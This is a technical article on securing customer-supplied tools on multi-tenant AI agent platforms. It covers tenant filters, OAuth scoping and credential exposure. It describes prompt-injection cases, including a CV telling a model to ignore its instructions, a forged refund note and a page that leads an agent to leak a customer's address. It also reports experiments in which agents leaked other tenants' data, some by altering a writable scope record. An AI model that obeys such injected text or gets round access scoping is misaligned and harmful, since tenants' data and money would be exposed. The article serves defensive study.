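# Isolating and approving customer-supplied tools on shared AI agent platforms

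## What a tenant-defined tool is and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which the model chooses a tool, calls it, reads the result and repeats this until the task is finished. Many organisations rent this loop from a platform, a shared service that runs agents for many customers at once, instead of building it themselves. Each customer organisation is a tenant, and its data and settings must stay separate from every other tenant's. The platform usually provides some tools, such as web search, but it cannot provide tools for every tenant's own systems, such as a shop's refund system or a clinic's diary. Many platforms therefore let tenants add tools for their agents to call, known as tenant-defined tools.

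The arrangement is useful but somewhat risky, because the platform runs programs its engineers did not write or sends requests to addresses they did not choose. A model determines when this happens and with what inputs, partly based on text from strangers.

On a customer-service platform with a few hundred tenants, one tenant, a bicycle shop, might register a tool named `issue_refund`, which is a web address on the shop's own server. When that address receives an order number and an amount, the server refunds the customer. Another tenant, a clinic, might upload a short program named `lookup_appointment`, which takes a patient's name and date of birth and returns the time of the next visit.

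### A tool call, step by step

The model never runs a tool itself. It writes a structured request, other software carries the request out, and the result comes back into the conversation, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*. For the bicycle shop the cycle goes like this:

1. The platform sends the model the conversation so far, together with a definition of each available tool. A definition consists of a name, a description in plain language and an argument schema, which lists the inputs and their types. For `issue_refund` these are an order number and an amount.
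2. A customer complains that a wheel arrived bent. Instead of answering in prose, the model writes the tool's name and a set of arguments, say order 4417 and 60 euros.
3. Ordinary software on the platform reads this request, adds whatever credential the shop's server demands (a credential is a key or token that proves the right to use a service) and sends it off.
4. The shop's server pays the money and replies. The platform puts the reply into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output.
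5. The model either requests another tool or answers the customer.

The model receives only a tool's definition and its results, not its implementation. If the clinic's program returned the right appointment but also copied the patient list to another server, the model would have no sign of the copying.

The arguments deserve just as much suspicion. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model samples them from a probability distribution that depends on everything in its context, so the user does not choose them directly and they do not follow from the user's identity. A schema check can establish that the amount is a number, but not that 60 is the right number or that this customer ever bought a wheel.

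*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information, so lookups count as well as payments. The paper also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act rather than only read.

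### Three ways to supply a tool

Tenants supply tools in three common forms, and ElevenLabs, which runs a platform for conversational agents, offers all three. The company tells developers in its guide *Tools*, "Where a tool runs decides what you can trust about it." Where the credential is kept matters about as much.

The clinic has chosen uploaded code, which the tenant writes and the platform runs on its own machines. In the version ElevenLabs describes in *Code tools*, the tenant writes a JavaScript function in a built-in editor, and the platform runs it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. The function may fetch data from approved domains. The platform stores the tenant's secrets and injects them into the function's context, so the tenant's code can use them while it runs. The clinic doesn't have to keep a server, but the platform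 must run many strangers' programs side by side.

The bicycle shop runs its code on its own systems and has given the platform a web endpoint to call. ElevenLabs calls this a webhook tool. A webhook is an HTTP request sent to an address that the receiver registered in advance, and in its older use it is just a notification. The tool that Docker documents in *Webhook Tool* still works this way. The agent supplies the text of a message and never sees or chooses the address. The model has a larger role with an endpoint such as `issue_refund`, because it fills in the arguments and reads the reply.

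An endpoint involves two credentials. The shop's server holds the key to the shop's payment account, and the platform never needs that key. The platform holds a second secret, which it uses to identify itself to the shop's server. According to ElevenLabs' *Webhook tools*, tenants configure such secrets once in the agent settings and then connect them to individual tools.

GPT Actions, a feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT, are endpoints of this kind. They belong to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for some purpose. The creator provides an OpenAPI schema, a standard machine-readable description of a web service, which specifies the server ChatGPT should call, the available operations and their parameters. OpenAI's *GPT Actions* describes a traveller asking what to pack for a weekend in Washington. The model first sends the city's coordinates to the US weather service and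 gets back a forecast office and a grid position. It then sends those to a second operation, gets the forecast and writes a packing list.

According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, an action can use no authentication, an API key or OAuth, a protocol in which each user signs in and the service issues a token for that user's account. With a single API key, all users' requests reach the outside service under the same credential, whereas OAuth lets the service tell users apart. The platform cannot control what the service then does with the data, and OpenAI tells users in *GPTs in ChatGPT* that it does not audit this.

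OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 and replace them with plugins, which bundle instructions, reference files and connected apps. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and those with an approved deferral have until 28 February 2027. Custom actions do not carry over automatically when a GPT becomes a plugin, so customers that depend on them have to set up and test replacement integrations.

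The remaining form is a remote server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that servers use to describe their tools and agents use to call them. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) traces the protocol to Anthropic in 2024; the protocol's latest version dates from 28 July 2026. The agent application requests a list of tools from the server, receives their names, descriptions and schemas, and can then call any of them by name (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). Some MCP servers run on the same machine as the application, but a remote one runs elsewhere and typically serves many clients.

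With an OpenAPI schema, the tenant submits a description and the platform stores it. An MCP server supplies its own descriptions, which its operator can change later, and one registered address may bring in dozens of tools. The operator may be the tenant or a third company that neither the tenant nor the platform controls. OpenAI warns that it has not verified such servers and advises developers to prefer one hosted by the service provider, such as the payment company Stripe's own server for Stripe. ElevenLabs, in *Model Context Protocol*, makes customers responsible for the security of any third-party server they connect.

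Who stores the credential varies. With OpenAI's API, the tenant keeps the access token and sends it with every request, and OpenAI passes it to the server without storing it. The server's operator receives the token whether or not the platform stores it.

The term "custom tool" does not specify which form is in use. Anthropic's hosted agent service uses it for yet another form, in which the platform reports the model's request to use a tool, and the customer's own application decides whether to run it and returns the result. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the platform's approval settings therefore do not apply to custom tools.

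### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A prompt injection is text that leads a model reading it to follow an attacker's instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. This is an indirect injection because the candidate does it without access to the software.

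Databases had a similar problem, which engineers solved by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model has no separate category for instructions and predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training and filtering can make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C treats the remaining risk as something designers have to plan around. An agent's exposure grows with every tool call, because step 4 of the cycle brings outside text into the context. The free-text note field in an appointment record can carry an injection, just as a CV can.

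The damage depends on what authority the agent holds. The agent can become a confused deputy, a program that someone leads into using its authority on the wrong party's behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had to record usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it the right to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file in that directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so the debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

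Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it, so that users can pass on only the access they already have.

Agents easily run into this problem, even without text from an attacker. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent for all employee salaries. The user is not allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. If R is the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs, the failure occurs when (user, database) ∉ R, (agent, database) ∈ R, and the agent runs the query for the user.

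Baig and colleagues argue that a language model is a worse deputy than Hardy's compiler. They call it a stochastic deputy, meaning that it holds more authority than a given request needs, can make different choices on identical inputs, and receives instructions through the same channel as data. Testing cannot certify such a program, because successful trials bound the failure rate but do not rule out failure. Baig and colleagues therefore conclude that the system's security must not depend on the model choosing correctly. This is close to Hardy's position, since he did not try to make the compiler better at judging file names either.

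### Four failures on one platform

Suppose the clinic is one of six under the same owner, each a separate tenant, and `lookup_appointment` takes a clinic number as an argument. The owner's credential covers all six. A patient's message, or an injected line in a record, leads the model to write the wrong number. The server confirms that the credential covers that clinic, as designed, and returns another tenant's patient data. According to Baig and colleagues, a single successful injection exposes everything the credential covers, whichever tenant the user was dealing with. Uploaded code can also leak data without involving the model, if the clinic's program can read files that another tenant's program left on the same machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises separate environments for workloads that must not share data.

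A tool can also leak a credential. The clinic's program needs a database password, and if an error message prints the password, the program returns the error as its result, the platform puts the result into the context, and the model may repeat it to a patient. This is a bigger exposure than reading one wrong record, because anyone with the password can reach whatever the clinic's account can, potentially from outside the platform, until someone revokes it. Webhook addresses for services such as Slack also contain a secret, so Docker hides webhook addresses from the agent. A credential proxy, which adds the real key to a request outside the sandbox, can keep the key from the tenant's code too.

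Shared capacity can run out even without an attacker or a leak. For example, if the platform has 200 workers for tool calls, shared among all tenants, and a call normally takes a fifth of a second, it can handle about 1,000 calls a second. If the bicycle shop's server then starts to hang and each `issue_refund` call occupies a worker for 30 seconds, seven refund requests a second are enough to fill all 200 workers. The clinic's patients then get no answer about their appointments.

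A platform with none of these defects can still carry out an unwanted action. For example, a customer pastes a paragraph into the shop's complaint form, written to look like a note from the manager approving a refund of 900 euros for order 4417. The model generates a refund call that concerns the right tenant, carries a valid credential, fits the schema and finishes in a tenth of a second. Surapani and colleagues describe a longer example, in which a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices from an inbox. One email contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finance. The read-only limit is lost in the handoff, and the payment service receives a call with a valid credential. The service can verify who is calling, but it can't detect that an email prompted the call.

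Tools that only read data can also be used to leak it. In an example from OpenAI, a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer in the company's records and put the customer's email address into a web link. Fetching the link discloses the address to whoever runs the site. A label (a "tool annotation") marking the lookup tool as read-only would be accurate but would not prevent the disclosure.

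David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This works for the clinic, where patients may see their own appointments, so an agent reading a patient's message may look up only that patient's appointments. It works badly for the bicycle shop, which wants its agent to issue refunds, because no customer has the right to issue one. The shop then needs a check outside the model on each refund, either a limit in its own server or a person who reviews the request before the money moves.

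## Keeping one tenant's data out of another tenant's calls

Keeping tenants' data apart takes less judgement than deciding whether to issue a refund, and software engineers were working on it before agents existed. A platform has tenant isolation if every row, file and cache entry that a call returns belongs to the tenant for whom the platform made the call. This definition covers only what calls return, so a platform can do much else correctly and still not meet it.

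Authentication establishes who is calling. When the owner of the six clinics signs in, it identifies the owner but not the clinic that the current conversation is about. Many services also check that the caller may access the tenant named in the request. That check can pass for the wrong clinic, as it did when the model wrote the wrong clinic number. Even when it passes for the right clinic, data can leak if the query pulls in unfiltered rows from a linked table or a cache returns an answer stored for someone else.

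### When the model names the tenant

Baig and colleagues define the second check using E(p), the set of tenants that a caller p may access. When p sends a request naming tenant t, the service returns t's rows if t ∈ E(p) and refuses otherwise. This works well with ordinary programs because their source code determines t, so an attacker who wants a different t has to change the code or steal the credential.

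With an agent that is no longer true, since the model writes t. A manipulated agent can reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t) over all t ∈ E(p),

which is everything the credential covers. For a receptionist with access to one clinic, this is no more than before. Most users of the hotel-management system that Baig and colleagues studied have access to few tenants, so the worst exposure comes from the operators who run large portfolios.

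Baig and colleagues don't object to filters that try to detect injections, but they don't think a guarantee can rest on them, because every filter misses some. If a filter misses one in a thousand, a platform that receives 10,000 hostile messages should expect about ten to get through. They therefore assume that the attacker controls every tool call the model makes, and ask what the server can still guarantee.

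### Taking the choice away from the model

Baig and colleagues first remove from the tool schema any argument that selects a tenant. `lookup_appointment` would then accept a patient's name and date of birth but no clinic number. An attacker might still get the model to try to look up another clinic's records, but the tool call would have no argument for specifying that clinic.

The server still needs to know the tenant, so it uses a signed token that the user gets by signing in. It verifies the signature, reads the permitted tenants from the token, and ignores any other information in the request about who the caller is. During development, the team found that its parser accepted digits from any script and converted them to ordinary integers. A group name written with Arabic-Indic digits therefore gave access to the same tenant as one written with Western digits, although an administrator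 would have seen them as two different groups.

The server must then restrict each query to the permitted tenants. Baig and colleagues apply this filter in a layer below the tools, so that someone writing a new tool cannot leave it out. If each tool adds its own filter, a server with 40 tools and 25 tables has up to 1,000 places where somebody can forget one. A missing filter causes no error message, and the tool returns too many rows.

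According to the paper, teams most often forget to apply the tenant filter to joined tables. A query can filter reservations by hotel and then fetch each guest's details from a customer table without a filter. The hotels in this system share a guest registry, so a reservation at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. For the worst pair of tables, this was true of 15.72% of rows, and every such record the team inspected held a name and a telephone number. About two fifths of the links between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. The software that builds queries now adds the tenant filter to joined tables automatically. This is presumably a drawback for the hotels, since a hotel can no longer use the join to see the details of a returning guest who first registered elsewhere.

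In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no recorded tenant, and the filter hid them from everybody. No data leaks, but an agent that counts the rows in that table will report far too low a number.

### Database filter or application filter

The safest place for the filter is the database. PostgreSQL and SQL Server offer row-level security, which attaches a rule to a table and applies it to every query, however the query is written. MySQL, which the hotel system uses, has no such feature, so Baig and colleagues built a substitute from views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. Each view returns only the rows in the current scope, and the application's database account can read the views but not the underlying tables. Code that queries those tables directly gets an error.

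Many teams cannot change a production database, or need lengthy approval to do it. They can instead put the tenant filter in one module of the application and send every query through that module. In the hotel system, the module builds each query and always adds the filter, and the function that runs queries rejects any that the module did not build. A forgotten filter then causes a crash, which somebody will notice. However, the application's database account can still read every tenant's rows, so any code that opens its own connection bypasses the filter.

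The live hotel system uses this weaker version. Changing the production database required formal approval, so the team tried the views only on a local copy. The views also give somewhat less protection than row-level security, because MySQL keeps the scope in a session variable that the application's account can overwrite. SQL Server can make the scope read-only until the connection closes.

In the paper's measurements, the safer design was also faster for users with many tenants. A user's scope is often a list of tenants. An index lets a database go straight to one tenant's rows, but several natural ways of checking whether a row's tenant is on a list make the database read the whole index instead. On one large table, a query of that kind took a median of 5.8 seconds. A version that first turned the list into a small temporary table, which a view can also do, took 0.1 seconds. The improvement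 depends on having an index on the tenant column, which about a fifth of the audited tables lacked.

The application filter writes the tenant list into each query, which becomes slow when the list is long. The median query time jumped from 1.1 seconds at 10 tenants to 10 seconds at 15, because the database switched to a different index. At 20 tenants it was 10.1 seconds, compared with 1.5 for the kind of query the views would use. Baig and colleagues attribute the jump to the lack of an index covering both the tenant and the marker for deleted rows. They could not add one to the read-only copy they were measuring, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the missing index causes most of the slowdown that appears to come from isolating tenants in this system.

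### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested whether the tool schema matters by giving agents a task about one hotel, on behalf of a user with access to three. Only the tool server held database credentials. They compared three versions of the tool using eight models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and three versions of GPT-5.6. They counted a trial as a leak if any result contained a row from another hotel. They determined this from the server's log, not from the agent's account.

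In the most informative trials, the user's message gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures, namely a comparison between properties.

| Version of the tool | Trials with this pretext | Trials with an observed attempt | Trials in which the tool returned another hotel's rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked against the user's access | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 0 |
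| Hotel argument, plus a prompt rule against retrieving other hotels | 33 | 0 | 0 |

When the tool took a hotel argument, the server's check stopped none of the 26 attempts to read another hotel's data. The 15 trials without an attempt all used GPT-5.6, which declined the request each time. When the tool took no hotel argument, it never returned another hotel's rows, although 12 agents obtained some by altering a scope record that the test had left writable. The signed token is meant to prevent that.

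Other trials used cruder attacks, either a user message that imitated a privileged system directive or hidden instructions in guest notes returned by the tool. With the hotel argument present, 46 of 132 such trials leaked data. GPT-5.4 mini followed all 18 fake directives but none of the 18 hidden notes, while Gemini followed all 18 directives and 9 of 18 notes. Claude and GPT-5.6 followed neither, although Claude had complied with the business pretext in all 18 of its trials. A model's resistance varies with the kind of attack and may change when the provider releases a new version, so a platform can't measure it once and rely on the result.

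Neither the prompt rule nor the missing argument allowed a leak in the pretext trials, but the prompt rule's result depends on the model obeying it. After 33 trials without a leak, the 95% confidence interval for how often models disobey still extends to about 10%, and the rule works only while it remains in the prompt and the model gives it enough weight. With the argument removed, the tool has no field for another hotel, so more trials would produce the same result whatever the model did, unless the server's code had a bug.

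The finding of no leaks in 33 trials is also weaker evidence for the prompt rule than it appears. Fifteen of those trials used GPT-5.6, which had declined the pretext without any rule. The other 18 used Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without the rule and in none with it. That is a large effect, but it was found in only one model, and 18 trials are too few to rule out a leak rate of up to about 18%. Baig and colleagues did not try the rule on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, the models that most readily obeyed the cruder attacks.

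The paper also reports 0 leaks in 108 trials of the cruder attacks against the two protected versions. This figure should be read with similar caution because all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had also resisted those attacks without protection. The case for removing the argument rests much more on the logic of the schema than on these trials.

The study covers a single system, and three of its four authors are affiliated with Fandaqah, the company that runs it. The security argument is not a formal proof, and it assumes, among other things, that administrators grant people access to the right tenants and that no data leaves by a route outside the filter. The tests of the live server's sign-in confirmed only that it rejects bad tokens, because the team did not create a valid token to test.

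### Search results from the wrong tenant

A database query at least asks for particular rows. Many agents also have a tool that searches documents and returns the passages most relevant to a question, and relevance has nothing to do with permission. If two bicycle shops share a search index, one shop's refund policy may be the best match for a question from the other shop's customer. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state the missing condition formally. For a user u and a question q, the search should return a document d only if

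relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is a relevance threshold and P is the access policy.

Arceo and Narsing varied whether the search applied the access policy and whether the agent loop ran in the client's software or on the server. Three invented tenants, representing finance, engineering and legal departments, each had 100 documents, with some overlap in topics. For each of the four combinations, they sent 300 questions aimed at another tenant's documents and 90 prompt injections.

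Without the access filter, 98 to 100% of the plain questions returned at least one passage from another tenant. The injections did so less often, in 80% of cases with the loop in the client and 62.2% with the loop on the server. An attacker had no need to trick the model, because the ranking was already returning other tenants' documents. With the filter, nothing leaked in any of the tests. The filter works regardless of the prompt's wording because it checks who the user is.

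A working filter should score zero in a test like this, so the zeros are reassuring but expected. The unfiltered rates depend a good deal on the set-up; in a separate test with artificial search data, 52% of queries leaked.

Once the filter was on, leakage was the same whether the loop ran on the client or the server. But if the loop runs in the client's software, someone who modifies that software can bypass the filter by calling an unfiltered search. Moving the loop to the server added about three seconds to a request in these tests, and the filter added about 19 milliseconds. A hosted agent platform already runs the loop on its own servers, so for its built-in search it only has to add the filter.

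Filtering out other tenants' passages after the search has ranked them leaks nothing, but it can miss most of the relevant passages from the agent's own tenant. Arceo and Narsing tested this with a search that fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then discarded other tenants' passages. With 100 passages in the index, it found all the relevant ones that should have been in the top five. With 1,000 it found 10% of them, and with 50,000 only 0.2%, because other tenants' passages had filled the list before the filter ran. Some search databases avoid this by applying the filter during the search, and the paper recommends these for production.

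### Pooled connections and shared caches

Platforms also reuse things between calls to save time, and whatever they reuse can carry one tenant's data or scope into another tenant's call.

Opening a database connection is slow, so applications usually keep a pool of open connections and lend them to requests. In the hotel system, the connection also stores the current scope. If a clinic's call received a connection last used for the bicycle shop, and no code had reset the scope, the database would filter for the bicycle shop's data instead of the clinic's. The query itself would be correct, and nothing unusual would appear in the audit log.

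The hotel system avoids this by opening a new connection for each request. Baig and colleagues had earlier described the overhead as negligible, but when they measured it, opening and setting up the connection took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. The traffic passed through a private network link, so the delay would be shorter for a server next to the database. They now think a connection pool that resets the scope whenever it lends a connection would be better. They have not built one, because a faulty reset would cause the silent leak they want to prevent.

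Cached tool results can also leak between tenants, and removing the tenant argument makes this more likely. Suppose a platform stores each result under the tool's name and arguments. If the clinic number is one of the arguments, the six clinics' results are stored separately. Without it, every clinic's call to list today's appointments has the same cache key, so the second clinic to make the call may get the first one's appointments. The platform therefore has to include the tenant from the token in the cache key, and the user as well if people at the same clinic are allowed to see different records.

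Saved conversations can leak in the same way, since they contain the results of earlier calls. Arceo and Narsing apply the access policy every time the software reads stored data, so a record that was safe to show one user is not automatically shown to the next. Their guarantee does not cover anything the model memorised in training, or side channels such as an unusually quick reply revealing that another tenant's data is cached.

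### The Asana incident

Asana, which sells project-management software, had an isolation bug in its MCP server in 2025. The server let AI applications such as ChatGPT read and update customers' projects. Asana released it on 1 May and discovered the bug on 4 June, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that published parts of Asana's notice to customers. The bug had apparently been there since the release.

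Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and notified customers on 16 June. Until that day, its public status page had described the outage as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server returned on 17 June, but customers had to reconnect by hand because Asana had reset every connection.

In a later quarterly report, Asana told investors that a flaw in how it had implemented the MCP feature may have made some customers' data accessible to other users of the feature. In a notice that UpGuard quotes, Asana said that the exposure was not the result of a hack and was limited to what the MCP user's permissions allowed for projects, tasks and other objects. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed the exposed data, but Asana asked customers to review what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to another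 organisation.

Asana told BleepingComputer that the incident affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana notified every customer who had used the server, so the figure may be a count of those customers. It doesn't show how many had data that reached someone outside their organization.

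None of these statements gives a technical cause. Asana promised customers a post-mortem on request, and outsiders offered their own explanations. Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, states as fact in *Asana AI Incident* that the server returned cached results without rechecking which tenant was asking, but it gives no evidence from Asana. Editors' comments in *NewsBites*, a newsletter from the security training organisation SANS, refer more generally to incomplete enforcement of access control. A cache error would fit what Asana disclosed, but so would a missing filter or a connection with the wrong scope. The incident is good evidence that an MCP server can fail to isolate tenants even without an attacker, but it reveals little about which part tends to fail.

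### A manager with several tenants

Removing the tenant argument works best when each session concerns one tenant. The owner of the six clinics may spend a morning on one clinic's diary while holding a token that covers all six. For users like this, Baig and colleagues let the model call a tool that lists the permitted tenants and then choose one, and the server checks that the choice is on the list. An attacker can't use this to reach a seventh clinic. But the model is again naming the tenant from among the six, and the server applies the same check that let through all 26 attempts in the experiment. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee keeps calls within the set of tenants the credential covers, but not within the one tenant a session is about.

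The version of the experiment without a hotel argument avoided this difficulty by fixing each session to one hotel before the agent started. A platform could do the same by having the owner pick a clinic from a menu outside the conversation and giving the session a scope for that clinic alone. To switch clinics, the owner would use the menu again and start a new conversation, since the old one still contains the first clinic's records.

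That doesn't help an owner who wants to compare missed appointments across all six clinics. Her legitimate request looks just like the pretext in the experiment. The pretext arrived in the user's own message, and the user had access to both hotels, so the agents arguably did what an authorised person had asked. Whether the 26 reads were leaks depends on whether the user really wrote the message and whether the employer had limited the task to one hotel. Baig and colleagues treat this as a question of authority that no injection detector can settle, which seems right, but it makes 26 of 26 less alarming than it first appears. The instructions hidden in guest notes are a clearer case, because no user wrote them. With the hotel argument present, they caused 9 leaks in 66 trials, all with Gemini.

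For comparisons, the platform or the owner could provide a separate tool that counts the missed appointments at each clinic in code and returns only the six totals. An injected instruction could still trigger that tool, but the result would contain no patient names. The log should also record which clinic each query covered. The hotel system's log lists the tables a query touched but not the filter it applied, so a query for the wrong hotel within a manager's portfolio looks the same as a correct one.

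## Limiting what a tool's credential can do and who can see it

A tool that returns only six totals still needs a credential to access the database behind it, and so does a tool that calls an outside service. For each credential, a platform has to decide which actions it allows, at which service, for which tenant and for how long. The platform also has to decide who can read the credential, since the model, the code in the sandbox, the tool's author and anyone with access to the logs could all see it.

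What a credential can do and who can see it are separate questions, though people often merge them. A platform can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose the bicycle shop gives the platform a key that gives access to everything on the shop's server, and the platform hides it from every model and program. An attacker who manipulates the agent can't copy the key, but can use it through whatever tools the agent has. If the key instead allows only refunds but a copy ends up in a log, everyone who can read the log can issue refunds.

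### Scope, recipient and lifetime

OAuth offers the most widely used ways to limit a credential. An authorisation server issues an access token, and the tool presents the token to the service it calls. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

An OAuth scope, such as `channels:read`, names a kind of access. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707; Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) points out that a scope usually describes what the holder may do but not where. If several services accept tokens from the same authorisation server, a dishonest one could present a token it receives to another. RFC 8707 therefore adds a `resource` parameter that lets the client name the service where it will use the token. The authorisation server writes that service into the token as its audience, and other services should refuse the token.

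This limits which service will accept the token but not who can present it, so a thief who finds the token in a log can still use it at that service.

Requesting one token for several services weakens the limit, because the token grants every requested scope at every one of those services. A client that wants to read a calendar and write to a contact list would get four rights instead of two, including the right to write to the calendar. Each service could also use the token at the other. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name one service per token. They add that when many tenants share a service, the address in the request should include the part that identifies the tenant, so that the token fails at any other tenant's address.

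### A ten-minute token for one shop

Suppose the bicycle shop's server belongs to a hosting company that serves many shops, each with its own address. A refund could then work like this:

1. The model requests `issue_refund` for order 4417 and 60 euros.
2. Software on the platform, not the model, identifies itself to the hosting company's authorisation server. It asks for a token with the scope `refunds:create` and names the bicycle shop's refund address as the resource.
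3. The authorisation server issues a signed token that expires in ten minutes.
4. The platform attaches the token to the call. The refund service checks the signature and the fields below, and then pays.

| Field in the token | Value | Example of what the service refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The bicycle shop's refund address | A refund from another shop's account |
| Scope | `refunds:create` | A request for the customer list |
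| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | A refund the next morning |

None of these fields contains the order or the amount, so a call prompted by the forged manager's note for 900 euros would carry an equally valid token. The token also lasts ten minutes. At a fifth of a second per call, a thief could make 3,000 refunds one after another in that time, unless the shop's own server had a limit.

An IETF specification adds a parameter called `authorization_details` to OAuth for finer limits, because an ordinary scope cannot express a permission such as transferring 45 euros to one particular merchant. With it, the shop could accept only tokens for 60 euros on order 4417. But this helps only if something other than the model determines the amount. If the platform copies the model's arguments into the token request and the authorisation server grants whatever it receives, the token will be for 900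 euros. To prevent this, the server would need to look up what the customer paid or ask a person.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an MCP client can start with few permissions and add more as needed. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope, and the client can then request a new token. The new request should also include the scopes the client asked for earlier, so that it doesn't lose them. As a result, the token's permissions tend to accumulate over a long session.

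A client may also request too much access at the start, because it asks for every scope on the server's published list if the server does not specify which ones it needs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack involving a broad token obtained this way, but defends the rule on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes matter and that the user and the authorisation server can decide during consent. The server's operator can prevent the problem by publishing only a short list of basic scopes.

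### Passing a token on to another service

Many tools call a second service to do their work. Suppose the clinic connects a scheduling company's MCP server, which reads a calendar that another company hosts. In the simplest design, the clinic's agent would send a calendar token to the scheduling server, which would forward it to the calendar.

In the current Model Context Protocol specification, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that was not issued for it and forbids it from passing a client's token on to another service. A scheduling server that forwards a client's calendar token must accept tokens meant for the calendar. It would then also accept one stolen from an unrelated calendar app, and the thief could use the server to extract data. A client with a calendar token could also go straight to the calendar, bypassing any rate limits or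 checks on the scheduling server. The calendar's log might attribute requests to the wrong party, which would make an incident harder to investigate.

The ban applies to what a server does with a token it has received. OpenAI's API sends a developer's token to an MCP server, which is allowed as long as that server's own authorisation server issued the token.

One alternative to forwarding is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). The scheduling server sends the token it received to an authorisation server, along with its own identifier and secret, and names the calendar as the target. The authorisation server checks the token and the credentials, then issues a new token for the calendar, possibly with a narrower scope. In the standard's worked example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

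The new token can represent the scheduling server through impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the clinic's user to the calendar, while with delegation it also has an `act` field that identifies the server acting for that user. Delegation makes for a better log, and the field can list earlier services in a chain, although the calendar may consider only the user and the current actor when making its decision. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing standards still lack a consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. The draft proposes one, with agents as a main use.

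Token exchange does not cancel the original token, so a stolen copy keeps working. If the authorisation server doesn't make the requester authenticate, a thief can also exchange the stolen token for others.

In practice, the calendar also has to trust the authorisation server that makes the exchange. If two unrelated companies run the services, there may be no such server. The scheduling server then needs its own token from the calendar's authorisation server, which usually means a second sign-in for the user. peteski22 (2025), in *MCPs Identity Crisis*, objected that the June 2025 version of MCP banned forwarding without providing a standard replacement, so even official servers could not follow the advice. In the July 2026 version, a server may act as an OAuth client of the second service and obtain a separate token there. That settles which token to use, but each server's developer still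 has to do the work of obtaining it. The objection is fair about the effort involved, but it is a weak argument for forwarding, because a protocol between agents and tool servers can't control how the calendar company issues tokens.

The rules also work only where implementations follow them. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and WorkOS (2026), which sells authentication software, reports that implementations still widely omit both the `resource` parameter and the server's audience check. A client that sends the parameter may still not get a token limited to the resource it requested, because MCP requires clients to send the parameter even to authorisation servers that do not support it. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, a draft by McGuinness and Hanson (2026), would have the authorisation server name the resource in its reply so that the client can check it.

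### Who can read the key

Many services don't offer OAuth and issue a long-lived API key instead. The platform may have few ways to limit what such a key can do, so it matters more who can read it.

In 2025, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* described keys stored where almost any program on a computer could find them. The security company found that official MCP servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps took their keys from configuration files, and that on macOS the Claude Desktop application let every user of the machine read its file. Some tools had users paste keys into the chat, and the coding applications Cursor and Windsurf saved those conversations, keys included, in files that every user could also read.

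These were desktop programs, but a hosted platform has similar weak points. Code in the same sandbox can read a key stored in an environment variable. If a key appears in a conversation, the model can read it, as can anyone with access to the saved transcript and possibly other tools. MCP forbids clients from putting access tokens in a URL's query string, which servers routinely log.

A tool's author can also gain access to credentials, a risk that is easy to overlook. Solace's *Secrets and Variables* describes this risk in its own agent software, where a tool definition can refer to a stored secret by name and also specifies the address to call. Anyone who publishes a definition can therefore send any secret the agent can look up to an address they choose. Solace relies on controlling who may publish tools and which secrets the agent's account can read. It does not restrict particular fields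 to prevent this, because a credential has to reach the endpoint that needs it.

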